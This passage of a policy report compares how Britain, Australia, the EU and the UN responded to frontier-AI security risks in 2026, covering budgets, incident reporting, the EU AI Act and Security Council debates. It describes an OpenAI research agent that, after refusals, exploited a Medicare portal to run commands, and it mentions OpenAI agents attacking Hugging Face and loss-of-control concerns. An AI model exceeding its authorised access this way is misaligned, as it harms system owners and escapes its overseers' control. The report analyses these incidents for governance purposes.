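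Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already gone much further in September, calling for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), examined gaps in the laws that apply to AI systems before and after companies deploy them. It mentioned OpenAI's July incident, but most of its concerns were about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. The argument for binding rules therefore doesn't have to rest on security, and a regulator created for the committee's reasons would examine recruitment software as well as rogue AI agents.

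On 30 November Burnham warned of "huge risks" from frontier models and said elected governments must shape the future of AI, according to the Cyprus Mail. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to discuss this, and he accepts that the existing approach may not always be enough. The G20 is a useful forum because both the United States and China belong to it, but it can't make binding rules. Narayan, asked whether British safeguards were futile without the Americans, said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it, LBC reported. A legal duty on American developers would be a clear example of going further, but he had not proposed one by early December.

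### What the October money buys

In October Chancellor John Healey announced a package of AI spending as part of his Budget plans. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the amounts:

| Spending line | Amount | Period stated |
|---|---|---|
| AI biosecurity: £100m for a laboratory, £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165m | None |
| AISI's testing and research | £120m | None |
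| Centre to find software weaknesses across infrastructure and the economy | £70m | None |
| National Cyber Shield, using AI agents for defence | £60m | None |
| **Protection, total** | **£415m** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies | £60m | None |
| Sovereign AI's research procurement scheme | £60m | None |
| Academy for advanced chip design | £18m | None |
| **Domestic capability, total** | **£138m** | |
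| Local AI partnerships | £30m | None |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years |
| Prize for useful AI | £15m | None |
| Work on how AI will change jobs and industry | £10m a year | Annual |

Without the last line, the package totals £621 million, two-thirds of which is for protection. The government also promised a cyber security training centre in Manchester but gave no amount for it.

The announcement doesn't give the periods over which the money will be spent, so nobody can tell from it how fast any of the protective programmes will grow. AISI's £120 million, for example, would amount to only £30 million a year if the institute spent it over four years instead of one.

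The £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures is the easiest protective spending to defend. It would help against a natural outbreak as well as an attack, so the case for it doesn't depend on how much AI helps someone build a weapon. The new biosecurity laboratory is more complicated because it relies partly on OpenAI and Anthropic, which will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the British government's own £100 million. The credits give scientists access to the best models, but the companies probably value them at retail prices, which can be well above the cost of providing the service. The laboratory would also depend on American models that the US government could withdraw, as it did in June. The British government would also be accepting a large gift from two companies whose products AISI tests.

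The centre for software weaknesses would use AI to find flaws, but HM Treasury describes no fund to help hospitals or water companies repair them. Unless repair teams grow too, organisations could end up with a longer list of known flaws, though they would know which to fix first.

The sums budgeted for domestic capability are small compared with the ambition behind them. In his speech, Narayan refused to accept a future in which Britain "depends on technologies it cannot understand or control", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. An £18 million academy can train chip designers but won't end Britain's need for foreign factories. The procurement scheme is partly for health and care, so less than the full £138 million is for technological independence. A small fund can still help a few British companies become useful suppliers.

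### Ninety-two days in Australia

Australia's plans grew largely out of one incident. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

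The portal lets researchers request figures through a public web page. The agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through that page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained that the agent had met clear refusals and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

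The damage appears to have been slight. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The portal was an old system separate from Medicare itself. Defence Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said OpenAI's models had visited three other official websites but seemed to have taken only public information.

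The delay in telling Australia was much more serious. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November, which Information Age used to reconstruct what happened:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI found the breach at some point, during a review of past agent runs, and had recorded it by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
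| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI's email passed through the agency that runs Medicare before reaching the prime minister's office |

OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent. They then had to confirm that the weakness was real. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting suggests that the company had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox, though it doesn't show that Altman knew of the breach.

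A rule requiring companies to report incidents soon after discovering them would have shortened the 29 days. It would have done little about most of the first 54 days, because OpenAI couldn't report what it hadn't noticed. Detecting incidents sooner would require companies to monitor their agents while they work. Australia was largely responsible for the last nine days, and a dedicated contact for urgent AI incidents would help.

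### What Australia has promised

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them, but it kept the review's findings secret. The recommendations are softer than some headlines suggested. In the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review only asks officials to consider options, including an offence for a developer whose model causes harm and who "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the review had recommended a new "failure to prevent" offence. The review also told the government to "consider" compulsory reporting, and accepting such recommendations only commits ministers to considering the measures.

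Ministers made a firmer promise in a separate announcement that day, saying they plan to legislate six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to keep their models secure during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The law firm notes that there was no draft bill, start date or definition of which companies would be covered. Ministers expect to introduce the legislation in 2027.

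The reporting duty should be the easiest to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome it, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* in the Czech trade publication Computertrends. It will be harder to decide how officials may use what a company reports. If every admission leads to a fine, companies have a reason not to look closely for problems. The review therefore suggested "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use disclosed information. These would encourage honesty, but they should not cover evidence that investigators find independently, or a careless developer could avoid punishment by confessing first.

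Whether current law allows punishment is also disputed. HeadTopics, which rewrites other outlets' news, reports that the agent broke no current law. The police, however, said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking laws usually require a person to intend the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. A "failure to prevent" offence would avoid this problem because prosecutors would have to show only that the company took too little care.

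Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The Australian government has a reason to hesitate, since it also wants these companies to build data centres in the country. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney.

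Much of Australia's other work is conventional. On 11 June, eight days before the Medicare breach, the Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026) announced the next stage of the national cyber strategy. The government added A$89.3 million over four years, partly for exercises that test how critical infrastructure would cope with an attack, according to *Securing Our Future*, home affairs minister Tony Burke's version of the announcement.

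Australia's official security advice also puts basic security first. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns agencies of a "vulnerability storm" because frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the advice tells agencies they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected. This approach is cheaper than Britain's plan to defend itself with AI agents, and agencies that follow it will lose less if a foreign supplier withdraws a model. However, people working by hand may fall behind attackers who use AI.

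In October the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, called AI the "defining force" in cyber threats over the past year. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity, up 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. It is unclear how much of that activity involved AI, and the agency may have become better at detecting threats. More unusually, it named the "unintended actions of AI agents" as a new threat, one to which the Medicare breach had already drawn attention.

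Foreign Minister Penny Wong featured AI prominently in a foreign policy speech on 24 November, saying it made foreign interference in democracy "faster, cheaper, and more difficult to detect". UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) presents the Medicare breach as one reason for the new policy, but Wong was describing a different danger. Foreign interference is deliberate, whereas the OpenAI agent behind the breach belonged to a company from an allied country and exceeded its instructions. The planned duties on developers are much better suited to preventing such a breach than to stopping a propaganda campaign run with open-weight models.

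### The EU's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives officials more power over frontier developers than British or Australian officials have. The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be one that could significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on a model. The examples in the Act's introductory text include help with weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control.

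A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable. The developer of any model in the category must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

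These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

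The Act gives the strongest legal powers in this comparison, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments did not want the EU supervising their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The EU could still regulate the models themselves because it has broad powers over products sold in its common market. The Commission can therefore investigate whether a commercial model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not how a French intelligence agency uses an AI system built only for its own work.

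Even this law might not have covered the Medicare breach. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading some aggregate statistics probably doesn't qualify. Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed, companies should also report serious cyber security breaches within five days of learning of them. But it is debatable whether the Medicare breach was serious enough, and whether the rules covered an agent that OpenAI was using only internally. Britain and Australia are considering near-miss reports, which would avoid some of these arguments.

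The Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package shortly before Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. The two main laws it had planned for the package were a Cloud and AI Development Act, to expand European data centres and cloud services, and a second Chips Act. Progress on chips is likely to be slow. The first Chips Act aimed to give the EU 20% of the world market by 2030, and the European Court of Auditors found in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to meet that target. New EU laws also need the approval of the European Parliament and member governments, which often takes more than a year.

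### If something goes wrong

By early December 2026, the three had very different legal powers but much the same exposure to a foreign cut-off:

| | Britain | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report an incident? | Operators of essential services report serious cyber incidents; frontier developers have no specific duty | Operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents; a duty on developers is planned | Developers of models with systemic risk, as well as operators of essential services |
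| Who can compel a frontier developer? | Nobody under a dedicated AI law; AISI relies on agreement | Nobody under a dedicated AI law; a regulator is planned | The Commission, through fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| What happens if a foreign supplier withdraws a model? | Users must switch; the state is funding domestic companies | Users must switch; official advice is not to depend on frontier models for cyber defence | Users must switch; the sovereignty package aims to expand European supply |

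The EU can order a model off its market, but it can't make a foreign company keep one available. Australia hopes that data centres on its own soil would preserve access to frontier AI after a diplomatic rupture, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. Local data centres would help if a war or a damaged cable cut Australia off from servers abroad, but not against a measure like Washington's order in June, which covered foreign users wherever the computers were.

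### Whether the warnings came first

Australia's planned law has the clearest link to a security concern, because ministers announced its duties alongside the review of the breach. But the government was already preparing AI legislation, so the breach probably made the law stricter and more urgent rather than prompting it. The Five Eyes warning of 22 June, which Australia signed, led to no comparable promise in the three months before the breach became public.

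The evidence that security warnings drove Britain's preparations is mixed. Ministers introduced the cyber bill before Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, so the warnings of 2026 can explain only the changes to the bill that they are now considering. The October spending came after those warnings and the summer's incidents, and the Treasury gives security as the reason for most of it. But the same announcement also includes promises of jobs, better public services and "good growth in every postcode", and a new prime minister had his own reasons to show that he was acting. Security concerns fit the £120 million for AISI well, but they explain much less of the money for local partnerships and prizes.

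The EU's case is the weakest. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, after the release of ChatGPT but long before the official warnings of 2026. The law had already set August 2026 as the enforcement date. The sovereignty package also predates the order against Anthropic, and it has an obvious commercial motive, since European cloud and chip companies want a larger share of their own market.

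## What has the United Nations warned of, and what has it set up?

Britain, Australia and the EU can each regulate companies that sell AI on their territory, but none can set rules for the whole world. The United Nations is the obvious place to try because almost every country belongs to it. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, has warned about AI with growing urgency since 2023. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, but no UN body can inspect a frontier model or give orders to its developer.

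### What the Secretary-General has said

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can bring problems to governments' attention, but he can't make them act. Secretary-General António Guterres first briefed the Security Council on AI on 18 July 2023. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight* (2023), he was worried about terrorists and states using AI to kill, attacks on infrastructure, disinformation, malfunctioning systems, and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons. He added that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks".

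Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, and named three possible models:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), through which governments agree standards for air travel;
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess climate research for governments.

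When the Secretary-General returned to the Security Council in December 2024, he raised a new concern about resources. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’* records him warning that AI data centres' demand for energy and water, together with a rush for minerals, was creating "dangerous competition for resources". He didn't repeat the earlier warning about existential risk, and he discussed human control mainly in relation to weapons and the use of force.

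He used his strongest language in September 2026. Days before world leaders met in New York, he called runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He seems to use "existential" loosely, since inequality does enormous harm but few people think it could end human life. His statement is better read as placing AI among the world's most urgent problems than as estimating the chance of extinction.

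Guterres also relied on what AI companies were telling him. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that on 16 September he was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown. He said nobody could ignore such concerns from people on the front line of the technology. He had also cited the developers' fears in 2023. His warnings bring those fears to a much larger audience but aren't separate evidence that the fears are correct.

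On 24 November 2026, Guterres warned the Security Council of three risks to peace and security, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said AI was already helping armed forces choose targets, and armed groups could get similar tools. AI-generated falsehoods made peace harder to negotiate, because "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace". He also said that commercial interests and rivalry between states had set off an uncontrolled race, which was straining supplies of energy, water and minerals.

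Guterres spoke to the Council about AI at least four times between 2023 and 2026. Three of those speeches show how his message changed:

| | July 2023 | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Wanted governments to agree a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026 | Repeated the 2026 deadline | Urged governments to start negotiating a treaty |
| Falsehoods | Feared a "defining moment" for disinformation | Warned that deepfakes could cause diplomatic crises | Said AI-driven falsehoods had already weakened trust in institutions |
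| Competition | Called for a race to develop "AI for good" | Warned of an "AI arms race" | Called the race "uncontrolled" |
| Energy, water and minerals | Not mentioned | Saw dangerous competition for resources | Said the strain was already inflaming tensions |
| Remedy | A new UN body | A scientific panel and a global dialogue | Common baselines for frontier AI, independent oversight, and accountability for companies |

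Neither Guterres's view of weapons nor governments' response changed much. He had asked governments to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but near the end of that year he was still asking them to begin negotiations. His tone on competition and his attention to companies changed much more. In November he told companies to recognise that they might be legally responsible when their products contribute to violations of international law, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

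Loss of control wasn't one of the three risks in November, although he had called runaway AI an existential threat two months earlier. The debate was about conflict resolution, which may explain the omission. He still asked governments to agree on common ways to evaluate frontier systems and verify their risks.

The claim about resources is the hardest of the three to assess. In the published accounts, Guterres gave no example of AI's demand for resources causing a conflict between countries, and many other industries want the minerals that AI needs. However, data centres can compete with their neighbours for electricity and water, and China's restrictions on rare earth magnets, which the United States negotiated over in 2025, show that minerals and chips can become part of the same dispute.

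Guterres also has an institutional interest. In 2023 he called the UN "the ideal place" to develop global standards for AI, a view one would expect from its head. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to keep pushing on AI.

### Five meetings of the Security Council

The Council held five main meetings on AI between July 2023 and November 2026. The country that holds its presidency, which changes every month, usually chooses the subject and invites the outside experts:

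| Date | Chair | Main briefers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, British foreign secretary | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Guterres; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University; Yann LeCun of Meta |
| 24 September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, president of South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
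| 23 September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face; Bengio |
| 24 November 2026 | Edgars Rinkēvičs, president of Latvia | Guterres; Mirjana Spoljaric of the Red Cross; Jenna Russo of the International Peace Institute; Frederick Humphries of Microsoft |

Britain's agenda for the Security Council meeting in July 2023 covered "opportunities and risks for international peace and security", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. Clark told the Council that governments could not leave AI to private companies. Three years later, The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* recalled that China had said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and that the United States had warned against using it to censor or repress people. The 2023 meeting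 produced no decision, but Guterres announced at it that he was forming an expert advisory body, which later helped shape the Assembly's plans.

In December 2024, Yann LeCun told the Security Council that there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", or even that they were much more dangerous than search engines and textbooks. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* also records his proposal that governments help train a free, open model for the whole world and remove regulatory obstacles to open-source AI. His employer, Meta, was then a leading publisher of open-weight models, so it stood to gain from such policies.

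LeCun's comparison with search engines was defensible in 2024, because the early trials on biological weapons had found little or no uplift from AI. The comparison is weaker now for hacking, because Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in AISI's tests in 2026, which no search engine could have done. Whether AI presents an existential risk is still disputed.

Li was less sceptical about the dangers. She proposed an international research institute that would pool scientists and money from many countries. Like LeCun's open model, the institute would have spread knowledge of AI more widely. Neither idea led to a decision by the Council.

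At South Korea's open debate in September 2025, Bengio said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still didn't know how to design AI that would always follow instructions and never harm people. Choi was more worried that a handful of companies in a few countries built all the leading models. She wanted researchers to develop smaller systems that learn from less data, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

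Many developing countries shared Choi's concern. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Governments in that position can see being left out of AI as a greater danger than an AI system nobody can control. The debate again ended without a decision.

### Altman and Amodei at the Council

The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the Security Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and prominent executives had begun to talk about slowing down. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This argument matters legally because the Council needs a security reason to deal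 with AI, since its job is to maintain international peace and security.

Altman asked for international standards, secure channels for sharing information, and "accurate and speedy" reports of safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had been slow to report.

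Amodei called AI the most important security issue facing the world. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons, common tests for models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious incidents. The agreement on biological weapons would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans developing them by any method. But the convention has no inspectorate to check compliance, and his proposals on testing and verification would address that weakness better than another ban.

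Bengio challenged the companies directly, saying that the AI race "is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman agreed that OpenAI wasn't trapped, and said it had slowed down by itself before and would do so again. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since calling for a slower pace. The releases show that "pacing" has no agreed meaning that an outsider could check, though they don't prove the companies were insincere, since a company can release a model it considers safe and hold back another.

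Delangue, whose company hosts open-weight models, argued that openness was part of the defence. Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself against the July attack, and he expected future attacks to come increasingly from closed systems while defenders relied on open ones (Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026)). The attack on his company fits this description, but it is only one case, and British officials have since reported Russian hackers adapting open models. Delangue's stronger point is that open models are cheap and private enough for organisations that cannot afford their own frontier model.

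The speakers sounded much more alarmed than those of December 2024, partly because of the incidents of July 2026 and partly because of who was invited. In 2024 the United States invited a prominent sceptic, while in 2026 France invited two executives who were calling for caution and a scientist who has long warned of catastrophe. The line-up is therefore weak evidence of how expert opinion as a whole had moved. The members again took no decision.

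Latvia's open debate two months later covered drones and other autonomous technology as well as AI. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) describes a plan to discuss how technology could help at every stage of a conflict, from early warning to rebuilding. Representatives of 85 countries and six international organisations took part, according to *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper Huế ngày nay.

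The speakers broadly agreed that people should supervise the technology, its use should follow international law, and diplomacy must remain central, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026). These principles are easy to accept because they don't specify what any government must stop doing.

Humphries told the Council that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Microsoft sells security products, and the figure doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI, but it fits what British officials had already found.

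### Why the Council has decided nothing

As of early December 2026, the Security Council doesn't appear to have adopted any resolution on AI. The nearest thing to a Council text is a statement that four of its 15 members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued on 31 December 2025. They promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's work and said that the use of AI must comply with international law. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that they avoided taking a position on how to govern AI, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

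The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all 15 members and usually carries less legal force than a resolution. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), it was due to adopt one on terrorism in September 2026, after reportedly tense talks about how to describe new technology. Even if the final wording covers AI, the statement would address terrorism and would not set policy on frontier models.

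The veto is a large part of the explanation, although no permanent member has had to use it on AI. In a vote on Iran on 17 September 2026, for example, a US proposal to extend UN monitoring of sanctions won 11 votes, two more than it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

A government that wanted binding rules on AI would face the same problem. Six days after the Iran vote, the United States told the Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia had said in 2024 that the Council was the wrong place to consider AI. With two of the five permanent members opposed, diplomats have little reason to spend months drafting a resolution.

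The veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting or invite Altman to speak. A single permanent member can therefore block a rule on AI but not a meeting about it, which helps explain why the Council keeps discussing AI without deciding anything.

Calling frontier AI a security threat therefore supports sending the issue to the Security Council, the one UN body that can bind every country, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, can each veto its decisions. In securitisation theory, Guterres and France have made "securitising moves", but the audience that could authorise exceptional measures hasn't accepted them.

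A narrow resolution might have better prospects. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Council ordered all countries to act against the financing of terrorism. It could similarly require them to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, which no permanent member openly wants. That would address one kind of misuse, but not rivalry or loss of control.

### What the General Assembly has agreed

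No country has a veto in the General Assembly, whose members have agreed on much more. The price is that its resolutions are mostly recommendations. It built its work on AI in steps:

| Date | What the Assembly did | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Adopted a resolution proposed by the United States | Safe and trustworthy civilian AI for development |
| July 2024 | Adopted a resolution proposed by China | Helping developing countries to build and use civilian AI |
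| September 2024 | Adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future | Digital policy, including plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| December 2024 | Adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain | Military AI and its effects on peace and security |
| August 2025 | Created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Evidence and discussion about civilian AI |

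The two 2024 resolutions on civilian AI passed without a vote, and the United States and China each supported the other's. The texts had different priorities, but neither limited either country's companies. Guterres described the Compact as the first framework on AI governance that every country had endorsed. Such broad support makes it politically useful, but also makes it unlikely to contain a rule that would have stopped anyone from doing something.

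That consensus had weakened by late November 2026. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Britain, the EU countries and Japan. The full Assembly must still vote on the draft.

The 57 countries were not all opposed to UN work on AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun. Still, the result means that governments are now willing to outvote each other on the UN's role in AI, which was not the case in 2024.

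### Civilian and military AI

Governments deliberately kept military AI out of the two earlier resolutions. According to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thought the military side was important but supported dealing with it in a separate text.

The UN already handled military questions separately. The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, and diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for years. Separating civilian from military AI also made agreement much easier. A developing country that wants help with AI for farming can get it without waiting for the United States, Russia and China to discuss how their armed forces choose targets. Governments that guard their military secrets could support the civilian resolutions without revealing them.

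This division between civilian and military AI works badly for frontier AI, because the same general-purpose model can be used for both. In 2026 the Pentagon agreed to use models from several commercial developers on its classified networks. The Panel and the Dialogue can examine the versions sold to the public, but their scope excludes those on military networks. The Assembly's resolution on military AI mainly encouraged governments to discuss the subject and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views, and it did not create any inspectors.

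The Assembly also set up a permanent forum on cyber security in 2025. Suppose an intelligence agency was testing an AI agent and the agent hacked a foreign hospital. The civilian AI bodies could say that the case was outside their remit because the agent belonged to the security services. The cyber forum could discuss the hack, but it deals with how states behave online rather than how developers test models. The talks on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply, because the agent fired no weapon. The hospital's country could still complain to the Security Council, but the responsible government might have a veto there.

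### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Panel has 40 members, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. It is meant to give every government the same evidence. This is most valuable to countries with no frontier developer and no equivalent of AISI, which would otherwise depend on what companies or richer governments tell them.

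In their preliminary report of July 2026, the members warned that rapid and unchecked use of AI could harm users' mental health and damage social, economic and environmental systems. They also warned that people could use AI as a "destructive tool" and that it might be difficult to control. These warnings are much broader than those of the US and British governments, which put hacking and weapons first. Harm to mental health or jobs may be a more immediate problem for many countries than either of those.

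By September the members were paying closer attention to control. As world leaders gathered in New York, the Panel published a brief on AI agents that covered the attack on Hugging Face and, according to *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026), the risk that people lose control of AI. The brief came out within weeks of the first detailed investigations, which was fast by UN standards, and gave diplomats a common account of the incident before the Council met.

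The brief is less useful as independent confirmation. Its account of the attack matches what investigators from METR and Redwood Research had already published in August. Bengio co-chairs the Panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two bodies are not fully independent of each other. But the Panel has a wider membership and a mandate from the Assembly, which may persuade governments that would ignore a report by a group of mostly Western experts.

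The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies, scientists and others discuss policy. Guterres launched it in New York on 25 September 2025, during a week of UN meetings on AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes that week as the start of a major effort. The Assembly scheduled the first full Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The Dialogue has no power to impose rules, and the proposals Guterres made after July suggest how much was still missing. In September he asked for a common framework for managing AI risks, and in November he asked for common baselines for frontier systems.

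A lack of money may limit even the discussion. Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no guaranteed funds to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. If only rich countries can send experts, the Dialogue will lose the broad participation that is its main advantage over smaller meetings, where the leading AI powers can talk more easily.

Governments' interest in AI has grown. Leaders and diplomats raised it in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But of the three models that Guterres named in 2023, the UN has so far built something close to only the IPCC, which requires the least of governments. Common baselines would be a step towards ICAO, but the UN has nothing resembling the IAEA yet.

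### What would nuclear-style inspectors count?

Speakers at the UN often compare AI to nuclear weapons. According to the Stimson Center, South Korea's president recalled in the 2025 debate that managing the nuclear threat had been the UN's central concern when it was founded. The IAEA is an attractive model because its inspectors can check what governments say.

They can do this because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare, hard to make and measurable. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Inspectors compare a country's records with the material on site to check whether several kilograms are missing, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal between visits.

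A finished AI model is a computer file, so someone can copy it, leave the original intact, and send the copy abroad in hours. Guterres acknowledged this difficulty when he first suggested the comparison, telling the Council that, unlike nuclear material, AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace". He also pointed out that powerful models were already available to the public and that private companies led the field.

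Belfield replies that inspectors should count the chips. In his proposal, an International AI Agency would build up its checks over many years:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a register.
2. Auditors follow chips from the factory to the data centre and make random checks for missing ones.
3. Large data centres report how much their chips are working, without revealing what they are working on.
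4. Auditors send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.
5. Inspectors visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the reports match what they find.

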